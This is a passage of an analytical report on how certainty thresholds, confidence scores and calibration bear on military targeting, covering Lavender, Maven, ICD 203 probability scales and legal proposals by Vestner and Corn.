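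Said's finding is consistent with legal tests based on what a reasonable attacker would have believed, since a reasonable belief can be false. But nobody has published an estimate of how probable the team thought it was that the car held a bomb, and the phrase "reasonable certainty" indicates little about that probability. It described the team's state of mind and the steps it had taken, which a team could satisfy with 70% or 95% confidence.

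### What intelligence agencies mean by "likely"

Intelligence agencies found decades ago that people can use the same words to mean different probabilities. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that colleagues who had approved the same sentence had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

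Intelligence agencies now publish scales that attach percentages to words that express probability. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which set analytic standards in 2015. British analysts use a "probability yardstick".

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
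| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The British scale leaves gaps between its probability ranges so that analysts do not argue over whether something is 79% or 80% likely. The drone crew that put the chance of a roadside bomb at 75% would write "likely" on either scale.

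ICD 203 treats "nearly certain" as a synonym for "almost certain". If the strike policies used the term in the same sense, near certainty would mean at least 95%. This is only a plausible reading, because no released strike policy refers to the scale. "Reasonable certainty" does not appear on either scale. A lawyer could not use them to turn PID into a number, because "reasonable certainty" could fit "likely", "very likely" or "almost certain" in ordinary English.

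These scales standardise how analysts report a judgement, but other rules determine what anyone may do about it. Depending on those rules, a report that a man is "very likely" a bomb-maker might justify more surveillance, an arrest or a missile strike.

ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which means the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Two analysts might both think there is a 75% chance that a warehouse holds weapons, but the one relying on a single informant should report low confidence, while the one with months of surveillance might report high confidence. The directive forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. Users of targeting software could make the same mistake, because its "confidence score" resembles a likelihood and they cannot tell from the number alone whether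 the program had one blurred image or a hundred clear ones.

Trained analysts with the same evidence can give very different probability estimates. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, estimates that he was there ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, as Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser recount in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015). President Obama remarked that the odds were about fifty-fifty and approved the raid. Troops on the ground could look at the man before deciding what to do, whereas a bomb would have destroyed the building whoever was inside. A 50% chance could therefore be an adequate basis for sending soldiers but a poor one for an airstrike.

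### Casualty cut-off values

Armed forces use more exact numbers when estimating harm to bystanders. American planners follow a procedure called collateral damage estimation. They identify the target, plot the area a given weapon would damage, and check it for civilians or civilian buildings. If there are any, they consider a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of attack. If some risk remains, they estimate how many people are likely to be there, using population figures that vary by building type and time of day, and then how many the weapon would probably kill or injure.

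Planners may compare the number of civilians a strike is expected to kill with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the value was 30, and a strike expected to kill at least that many civilians needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. According to press reports that summer, commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld approved them all. The value therefore determined who had to approve a strike and did not cap civilian deaths. Strikes below the value still had to be proportionate, and killing 29 people to destroy one truck could be excessive.

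A cut-off value does not indicate whether the target is lawful. Suppose planners expect a strike on the warehouse near the railway to kill three civilians, and the cut-off is five. The local commander can approve the strike, but that does not make the warehouse any more likely to be a military store. Planners make the estimate on the assumption that they have identified the target correctly, and they do not count the target among the civilians. In a strike like the one in Kabul, they would have left Ahmadi, the target, out of the total.

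In *Targeted Killing and Accountability* (2014), the law professor Gregory McNeal reported US military figures from Iraq and Afghanistan on why strikes had caused collateral damage. Failed positive identification (PID), for which the standard was "reasonable certainty", accounted for 70% of cases, and weapons malfunctions for 22%. In the remaining 8%, a commander had foreseen the harm and decided that the target justified it. The figures come from the military's own reviews and cover only the cases it recognised, but they suggest that its most elaborate calculations addressed one of the smaller causes of civilian harm.

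### Lavender

The most detailed public account of a numerical threshold for identifying people concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a program called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Developers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then searched the rest of the population for similar traits, such as belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

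According to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and concluded that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. At its peak, the program had marked some 37,000 people. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them had only a loose connection with militants or none.

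There is little reason to expect that the 90% result held. One officer said that the number of people on the list changed constantly because it depended on the army's threshold for classifying someone as a Hamas operative. When commanders wanted more targets, they could lower the threshold, which added the people identified with the least confidence. A 90% result for an earlier, stricter list would not apply to them.

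The training data also changed the standard. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included some civil defence workers. A program trained on such examples will flag similar people. If the checkers also accepted civil defence workers as affiliated with Hamas, the 90% counted as correct would include people who were not fighters under any of the legal tests. Affiliation is the wrong thing to measure, since Hamas also ran ministries and a police force. Nor does a 90% accuracy rate mean that a given person has a 90% chance of being a fighter.

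The officers said that the human check on each name often took about 20 seconds and served mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The program sometimes picked out police officers, relatives of militants, or people who had acquired a militant's old phone. The officers also described an allowance for civilian deaths, separate from the score that determined whether a man was a target. In the early weeks of the war, the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill a junior militant.

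The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claim. It told *The Guardian*, which published the officers' accounts at the same time, that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. But in a public talk in February 2023, the head of the AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit had described a tool that started from known militants and searched for others who resembled them. That description makes a flat denial that such software exists hard to accept. It does not show how much checking analysts did during the war, which the officers and the IDF still dispute. The IDF has not released the cut-off or the sample behind the 90% figure.

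### American practice in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, the written American standards have changed less than the rules on who can approve airstrikes and whom they can target. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, relaxed those rules in February 2025, a change that CBS News reported and he confirmed online. Strikes planned in advance had previously gone through several layers of review, which under President Biden ran through the Joint Staff and the executive branch. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, also found that the administration had lowered the level of approval for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Counterterrorism strikes still formally require near certainty about bystanders, but a more junior officer, closer to the operation and with fewer people to object, may now decide whether a strike meets that standard.

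The department also cut the staff who studied why strikes go wrong. In 2022, after years of heavy civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, it had adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. Specialists working under the plan mapped where civilians lived and worked, advised on targets, and investigated mistakes. The plan's main centre had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). Officials told Turse (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026) that it still had nine in July 2026 and could not investigate major incidents, including the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

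Commanders had advised against the cuts. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that Hegseth polled them in early 2025, offering options that ranged from losing 65% of the staff to closing the programme. Nine chose to keep as much as the options allowed, and two rejected all the options and asked for the full programme. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists. It warned in a memo that losing them would mean an "increased risk of target misidentification" and make US operations less efficient. Misidentification is a military problem as well as a humanitarian one, because a strike on the wrong target also misses the intended one.

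In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that the department had not fully implemented any of the plan's 11 objectives and might not be complying with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. Some of the delay came from hiring problems and weak oversight before 2025. The department had also stopped funding a database of civilian-harm incidents due to start operating in October 2025, which could have helped show how often "reasonable certainty" turned out to be wrong. The under secretary for policy disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. By August, according to Rose and Allam, the department was considering partly restoring the programme. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that a month later the department sent no delegation to a NATO headquarters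 meeting on civilian protection, part of an effort the United States had co-founded.

Software has taken over some of the work. Before the cuts were complete, the centre added a layer of civilian data to the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-enabled command software, and built an AI assistant to help staff analyse such data. In one exercise, the assistant cut by 97% the time staff needed to validate information about civilians. The Department of War gives no figure for the accuracy of the results.

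The official casualty count cannot fill the gap. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries in 2025 to US forces, all from three strikes in Yemen in April. The report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured in the strike near Saada, but its text reverses these numbers, and only the table matches the total. Fifteen other incidents in Yemen were still under assessment in February 2026. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) argues that the military has left dozens of victims unaccounted for.

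The department records civilian casualties only if it concludes that they "more likely than not" occurred, which means a probability above 50%. If assessors thought each of ten strikes had a 40% chance of having killed a civilian, they would record no deaths, although about four of the strikes probably had killed someone. This rule may be sensible for acknowledging individual deaths, but it makes the total a poor measure of how often strikes kill civilians.

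The thresholds that matter most for identification remain secret. Under the 2017 rules now in force, the United States has not disclosed how certain its officials must be that a target is present. Rules of engagement are normally classified, so the public does not know what positive identification (PID) has required in the war with Iran, or whether commanders there have a casualty cut-off. The United States also has not published the minimum score, if there is one, at which Maven shows an operator a possible target.

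## When a confidence score is a probability

Even if the United States published the minimum score at which Maven shows an operator a possible target, nobody could work out from that number how often the program is wrong. An officer can read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that a target is lawful only if the program's label was right in about nine in ten test cases with that score. The tests must also have resembled the place where the officer is using the program, both in what the sensors show and in how common lawful targets are. The label must also correspond to a legal category, which "truck" and "rifle" do not.

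### Calibration and how testers measure it

A program is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) use the example of rain in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* When a calibrated program puts the chance of rain at 80%, it rains on about 80% of those days. If a program puts the chance at 90% and it rains on only 70% of those days, the program is overconfident.

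Neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition, are often overconfident. Training pushes the score of the correct label towards 1. A large network can keep raising its scores on the training images after its accuracy on new ones has stopped improving, which makes it overconfident. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes an image classifier whose scores were too close to 0 and 1.

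To measure calibration, testers run the program on cases whose answers they know, sort the cases into bands by score, and compare the average score in each band with the share the program got right. The figures below are from an invented test on 1,000 buildings that a program scored as more likely than not to be military stores.

| Score | Buildings | Average score | Share that were military stores | Gap |
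|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.60 | 100 | 0.55 | 52% | 3 points |
| 0.60–0.70 | 100 | 0.65 | 57% | 8 points |
| 0.70–0.80 | 150 | 0.75 | 64% | 11 points |
| 0.80–0.90 | 250 | 0.85 | 70% | 15 points |
| 0.90–1.00 | 400 | 0.95 | 79% | 16 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to bands with more cases:

*ECE* = Σ (cases in band / all cases) × |average score − share correct|

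Here it comes to 0.129, or about 13 percentage points. The warehouse near the railway scored 0.87, but only 70% of the buildings in its band were stores. An officer who took the score at face value would expect to be wrong about 13 of every 100 such buildings, but would be wrong about roughly 30.

A calibrated program can still be useless. If half the buildings in a town are military stores and the program scores every building 0.5, its calibration error is zero, but the scores do not help anyone find a store. Buyers therefore need to know how well the program separates stores from other buildings, as well as how well it is calibrated.

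High scores are also hard to check. Suppose testers check 100 buildings that scored 0.99 and find one mistake. That is consistent with good calibration, but a program that was right only 97% of the time would make one mistake or none in about a fifth of such tests. The difference matters in a large campaign, because an error rate of 3% instead of 1% triples the number of wrong targets.

### Base rates

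A program can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose it examines 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters, and correctly classifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. It flags 1,900 fighters, but it also flags 5% of the 98,000 civilians, which is 4,900 people. The chance that a flagged person is a fighter is therefore 1,900 out of 6,800, or about 28%.

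The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the program runs, the odds that a person picked at random is a fighter are 2,000 to 98,000, or 1 to 49. The program is 19 times as likely to flag a fighter as a civilian (95% against 5%). Multiplying the initial odds by 19 gives odds of 19 to 49 that a flagged person is a fighter. That is again a probability of 28%, although a company could truthfully advertise the program as 95% accurate.

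The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of fighters among the people the program examines.

| Share of fighters among people examined | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|
| 2% | 28% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 32% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% |

If 2% of the people screened are fighters, a flagged person has a 90% chance of being one only if the program wrongly flags no more than about one civilian in 460, instead of one in 20.

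Developers often train and test programs on roughly equal numbers of each category, because a program learns little about fighters from very few examples. A score of 0.95 could be calibrated in a test where half the people are fighters. In the district with 2,000 fighters, the same score would mean a 28% chance that the person is a fighter.

Users can correct for this if they know the true base rate. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) advises hospitals to reweight their test cases to match the mix of diseases they expect, which they can estimate from sources such as past patient records. An army may have a rough estimate of the enemy's total strength, but it seldom knows how many fighters live in a particular district. If it assumes that 10% of residents are fighters when only 2% are, it will think that a flagged person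 is probably a fighter when he is probably a civilian.

Armies can also raise the base rate by narrowing the search. Among men leaving a building from which someone has just fired rockets, fighters may be common. A program that scores a whole population, as Lavender reportedly did, starts from a much lower rate. A second source also helps if its errors are independent of the first program's. If such a source, with the same 95% accuracy, also flagged the person, the chance that he was a fighter would rise from 28% to 88%. Two programs trained on the same data would probably share many errors, so their agreement would raise that chance much less.

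### When conditions change

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives his account, and Military Times confirms the year. The program did well with a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90%. He blamed the training data.

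These are an official's round figures for one experimental program. They show how large the gap between confidence and accuracy can be, but not how often such failures happen. An officer who attacked only at scores of 0.9 or more would have expected one error in ten attacks and could have made seven or eight.

The scores stayed high because a classifier has no built-in way to detect when an image is unlike anything in its training data. From above, a lorry carrying pipes may share enough lines and shadows with a missile launcher to score highly as one. If the program must divide its scores among a fixed list of labels, it also cannot give a high score to "something else".

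Researchers have found the same pattern in civilian image recognition. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration worsened under changed conditions even when the program kept part of its accuracy. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a program trained to read digits on two collections of images had a calibration error of about 1.5 percentage points on similar images and about 16 points on a third collection. The task was still to read a single digit, whereas in a war the cameras, weather, terrain and enemy's equipment can all change at once.

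An enemy also has a reason to change the conditions. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud, where criminals keep changing their methods to avoid detection. Fighters who learn that a program looks for convoys of pickup trucks can travel in buses. The program may then miss the fighters and still give high scores to farmers in pickups.

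Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Project Maven's software was about 60% accurate and human analysts 84%, and both figures now circulate widely. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and Maven did worse outside deserts because its training data had emphasised them. Nordot adds that the task was to identify a tank and that Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow.

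The 2024 figures predate the 2026 war with Iran, in which US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively to speed up targeting (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). The software may have improved a great deal in between. The figures also leave out false alarms. A program that recognises 60% of tanks might almost never mistake a lorry for a tank, or it might do so constantly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections in its first years were wrong, although in one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

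### What the labels stand for

Testers can fill in a calibration table only if they know the right answers. This is fairly easy for missile launchers, because testers can photograph real ones. For fighters, they mostly have to rely on analysts' opinions. If the analysts label every man with a radio as a fighter, a program trained on those labels can match them perfectly and still be wrong about which men are fighters.

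Analysts also disagree with one another. The usual test gives each image a single correct label, whereas *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* also considers data that record how people's answers were divided. Suppose six of ten analysts think the man beside the road is burying a bomb and four think he is clearing a ditch. A score of 0.95 for "bomb" is close to perfect on a test that records only the majority view, but it is far too high compared with the 60% of analysts who chose that answer.

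Strikes seldom provide the missing answers. The target has been killed or destroyed, and the attacker may have nobody on the ground to investigate. The available evidence can mislead, as it did in Kabul, where the strike team took a second blast as proof that the car had held explosives. Strikes also produce evidence only about the people attacked, so an army learns little about how many fighters the program missed or how many people with middling scores were civilians.

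Written records can also be wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports on the failures in US target databases that led to the 2026 strike on an Iranian school, where the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. A program tested against such records would be marked correct when it repeated their mistakes. Some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public maps will catch some of these mistakes.

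Even a correct visual label leaves the legal question open. Suppose a program gives a score of 0.9 to "rifle" for a man in a drone video, and that this score is perfectly calibrated. In his district, 40% of the men who carry rifles are fighters, and so are 5% of the men who do not. The chance that he is a fighter is then:

0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.365

Even if a better camera made the crew certain about the rifle, the chance would rise only to 40%. The rest of the doubt is about why men in that district carry rifles, which the video does not show. They may carry them for protection against robbers. Even a member of an armed group is not always a lawful target, because the law protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

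*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a classifier trained on 20 types of vessel from a directory of warships. When shown a photograph of a whaling ship, the classifier gave 28% to "training ship" and 20% to "patrol boat", a score raised by the harpoon on the bow. "Whaling ship" was not among the labels, so no score could have been right. The white paper treats "training ship" as a rather civilian category, but navies own training ships too, so someone would still have to work out whose ship it was.

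### Recalibration

Developers can correct overconfident scores after training. In temperature scaling, they divide *z* by a constant before applying the formula, choosing the constant that best fits the scores to a set of cases with known answers. The warehouse had a *z* of 1.9 and a score of 0.87. If the best constant is 2, *z* becomes 0.95 and the score falls to 0.72, close to the 70% in the calibration table. Another method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the frequency observed at about that level, while ensuring that a higher original score never gets a lower new one.

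These methods work well when conditions stay the same. Nizri and colleagues used isotonic regression on a program that forecast rain in Australia and cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008. The error fell from 0.064 to 0.006 for a program that predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Accuracy barely changed in either case, because recalibration adjusts the scores without making the program better at telling rainy days from dry ones. An army that recalibrated its software would still have roughly the same list of buildings in the same order, but with better-calibrated scores.

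Recalibration requires labelled examples from the setting where the program is used. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in unfamiliar settings, notes that temperature scaling assumes test cases from the same conditions and that recalibrating without them is difficult. Scores may also be too high for one type of object and too low for another, in which case a single constant cannot correct them all. The Air Force could have corrected its missile program's scores with enough labelled images from the new sensor, but without those images it would have had no sign that the scores needed correcting.

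### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. For example, testers who want sets that include the right answer 90% of the time could calibrate the method on 99 buildings whose use they know.

1. For each building, they subtract the score of the correct label from 1. The result is high when the program was badly wrong.
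2. They sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Say it is 0.60.
3. For a new building, they include every label whose score, subtracted from 1, is no more than 0.60. That means every label with a score of at least 0.40.

The warehouse scored 0.87 for "military store" and therefore 0.13 for "ordinary building", so its set contains only "military store". A building with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 would get both labels, which leaves its classification undecided. If the testers wanted 99% instead, they would take the highest of the 99 results. If that were 0.90, any label scoring at least 0.10 would qualify, and the warehouse would get both labels too.

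The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, as long as the new buildings come from the same mix as the 99. But it is an average over all cases. Zhou and colleagues imagine a program that would satisfy a 90% guarantee because it has memorised 90% of the cases it will meet, although it is wrong about all the others. The program in the base-rate example satisfies a 95% guarantee, since it labels 95,000 of the 100,000 people correctly, but 72% of the people it flags are civilians.

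Mehrtens and colleagues tested the method on medical images. On photographs of skin, it fell short of its guarantee for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, but exceeded it for harmless moles, so it met the guarantee overall. On tissue slides, the guarantee failed when the images came from hospitals that had not contributed training data, or when the researchers changed the proportions of healthy and cancerous samples. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee.

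They also warn that the method is of little use when there are only two labels. A program could meet a 90% guarantee by giving both labels in 90% of cases and a single wrong label in the other 10%. Every definite answer would then be wrong. This is an extreme case, but targeting software often has to choose between two labels, and its definite answers are the ones that lead to attacks.

Research in 2026 has eased some of these problems. Zhou and colleagues use a small number of labelled cases from the new setting to train a second program that predicts when the first is likely to be wrong. The sets then grow in the cases where the first program is unreliable. In their experiments, this covered the difficult cases much better than existing methods while keeping the overall guarantee. The method still needs those labelled cases, and they note that nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual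 case without strong assumptions or uselessly large sets. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) likewise cautions that an overall guarantee does not extend to subgroups and need not hold when conditions change.

The doubt rule concerns the particular person or building that someone is about to attack. Conformal prediction could help an army identify cases that need more investigation, but a 95% guarantee is not evidence that a given man has a 95% chance of being a fighter.

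### Abstention

A program can also decline to answer when its score is too low. Mehrtens and colleagues prefer this to conformal prediction for choosing which answers to trust. Testers look for a cut-off above which the program's answers are right at a chosen rate, say 95%, and use enough cases with known answers to be confident that the result is not luck. The guarantee covers only the answers the program gives.

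Guaranteeing accuracy can take a lot of data. With 1,000 tissue images, Mehrtens and colleagues could guarantee only limited accuracy, because too few cases scored above a strict cut-off to support a firm estimate. With 10,000 images, they could guarantee higher accuracy. An army would also need a separate guarantee for the label "fighter". If most of the confident answers are "civilian", the program can reach 95% accuracy overall while being wrong about most of the people it labels as fighters.

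In the white paper's scenario, a submarine's software processes images of the whaling ship, and it displays a warning because none of its scores is clearly the highest. The officer zooms in, recognises the harpoon, and dives to avoid a collision. The design is sensible, but it worked because the scores for the unfamiliar ship happened to be low. The Air Force program's scores for unfamiliar images were high, so a rule to abstain below 0.8 would have stopped few of its errors.

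### Confidence in words

In the white paper's third scenario, an assistant helps an operator find an eligible target through a chat-like exchange, taking the rules of engagement into account. A language model in that role might write that a building is "very likely" a command post, or that it is 90% sure. The model produces these phrases by predicting words, as it does all its text, and nothing in that process makes its stated confidence match how often it is right.

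Testers can check phrases such as "very likely" the same way they check scores, by collecting the cases in which the model used the phrase and counting how many were correct. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) describes language models as particularly prone to overconfidence, but the research it cites for this dates from 2023 or earlier, so it does not measure current models. Unlike scores, phrases can also mean different probabilities to different readers, as they did to Sherman Kent's colleagues.

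### How operators respond to scores

People can learn to discount an overconfident program if they find out when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers showed 200 participants a program's answers to a visual puzzle, with its confidence in each, and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. Participants given an overconfident program accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds, but only 19% in the last ten of 50. The participants learned the result immediately after each round, whereas a drone crew may wait months to learn whether it killed a fighter, or never find out. When higher confidence meant the program was *less* likely to be right, 44% of participants failed to adapt even with this feedback.

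Seeing a program's confidence also changes how confident people are in their own judgments. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted strangers' incomes, first alone, then with a program that displayed its confidence, then alone again. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the program's and stayed there after the program was removed. Immediate feedback weakened the effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the program's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. An officer who says he independently reached 90% certainty about a target may therefore have been influenced by the confidence the program displayed.

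Better calibration does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Nizri and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor event after seeing a rain forecast. Calibrated forecasts alone did not bring the decisions into line with the predictions. The decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the numbers for the way people misjudge probabilities. For example, they displayed a true 80% as 90% because people tend to treat 90% as 80%. In targeting, this adjustment would create a new problem, because an investigator who later read the log would find a score that the designers had deliberately made inaccurate.

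Studies of life-and-death decisions give mixed results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in two simulations identified people as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy, and so to kill, than from enemy to civilian.

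Soldiers may be harder to sway than civilians. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy within seven or ten seconds, then offered them advice from a program or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong advice from the program in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, though some participants may have been sure of their own answers.

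The experiment used no numerical scores. The researchers told participants either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the testing was extensive and 4.6% when told it was unfinished, while civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. The cadets seem to have paid attention to evidence of reliability, as an officer must when using a calibration table. But the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI may explain part of the difference.

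The largest military study found that personnel were reluctant to trust software. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real targeting program and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the program, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations. The study also measured willingness to approve strikes, and people who reject more of a program's recommendations may be rejecting good ones as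 well as bad.

Rejecting a system's correct identification can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew overrode it.

Experiments cannot easily reproduce months of routine. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people more often made mistakes by following automated systems when the systems were constantly accurate than when their accuracy varied. Improving a targeting program could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for operators to catch.

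## Fixed and tiered numerical thresholds

Before considering any particular target, an armed force could set the level of certainty an attack requires. Vestner argues that targeting software will make this necessary, and gives 80% as an example. Geoffrey Corn proposed four levels that depend on the kind of target. He stated them in words, but surveys of American judges can be used to attach rough percentages to them.

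### The case for a single number

Vestner's argument about the doubt rule has six steps:

1. AP I does not specify how certain an attacker must be, so the rule relies on a commander's reasonableness.
2. Doubt is closely linked to uncertainty.
3. People can express uncertainty as a probability.
4. Software can compute from sensor data how likely it is that a target is lawful.
5. Armed forces therefore need to define the exact probability at which doubt ends, and treat anything lower as doubt.
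6. That probability must be at least 50%, because below it there would be more uncertainty than certainty.

Under step 5, for example, a force might require 80% certainty that an object contributes effectively to military action, or that a person who appears to be a civilian is not one. Vestner accepts that the figure could differ between situations and targets.

The first step is right, but the second needs more support than the dictionary entry Vestner cites. Most legal standards for doubt allow an attacker some uncertainty, so only a certain amount or kind of uncertainty can count as doubt. A probability expresses the amount but not the kind. Intelligence agencies separate likelihood from confidence for this reason. An officer has more reason to hesitate over an estimate of 80% if another hour of watching could change it greatly.

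On step 3, Vestner writes that doubt can "easily" be quantified. This is true of missile launchers, because testers can count how often a program recognises them. But a probability about a man's intentions is usually just somebody's degree of belief. The drone crew's 75% for the man with the spade, for example, was not based on any count. Election forecasters also give probabilities for single events, but they can compare many forecasts with results, which strike teams can seldom do.

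Step 4 is the weakest. A program computes a score for a label, and the score is a probability only if the program is calibrated. Even then, several legal conditions may have to hold at once, such as the three in the ICRC's test for direct participation. If each condition had an 80% probability and they were independent, the probability that all three held would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The conditions probably tend to occur together, which would raise the figure, but a force would still have to specify whether an 80% threshold applied to each condition or to all three together.

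Software needs a threshold, as step 5 implies, but that threshold need not define legal doubt. A force could set its software to show an officer every building that scores 0.80 or higher, and still require the officer to decide whether any serious doubt remains. Vestner expects the software threshold and the legal standard to merge in practice, because commanders who use such tools would come to rely on the programmed definitions, and armed forces would find it simpler to apply the same definitions everywhere. Allies might then share their thresholds and make the law more definite, although Vestner concedes that some states may prefer to keep their flexibility.

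The reason given for the 50% minimum is not quite right. A building with a 10% chance of being a military store involves little uncertainty, because it is very likely civilian. A better reason is that a target below 50% is more likely to be civilian than military. Even so, 50% is a low minimum for a rule that resolves doubt in favour of civilians, because an attacker who strikes targets with a 51% chance of being military would be wrong about nearly half of them. Vestner gives no argument for choosing 80% rather than 70% or 95%.

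### Corn's four tiers

In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, Corn (2012) borrows from American law on searches and arrests. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires searches to be reasonable, and courts demand more evidence for more serious intrusions. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched three men pacing outside a shop and peering through its window. He suspected they were planning a robbery, patted one of them down and found a pistol. The Supreme Court held that a frisk requires only "reasonable suspicion", based on specific facts and the inferences an experienced officer draws from them. An arrest requires the higher standard of "probable cause", which means a fair probability that the person has committed a crime.

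Corn adds two standards that American courts use in civil cases and applies all four to targets.

| Proposed target | Standard | What the commander needs |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, equipment or facilities in an area with few civilians | Reasonable suspicion | Some specific fact that supports an experienced commander's instinct |
| An object or place that is normally civilian | Probable cause | A fair probability that it is militarily significant, even if other explanations are plausible |
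| An apparent civilian in an area of active combat | Preponderance of the evidence | Evidence that the person is more likely than not taking a direct part in hostilities |
| An apparent civilian outside the conflict area | Clear and convincing evidence | Evidence that clearly establishes membership of an enemy force |

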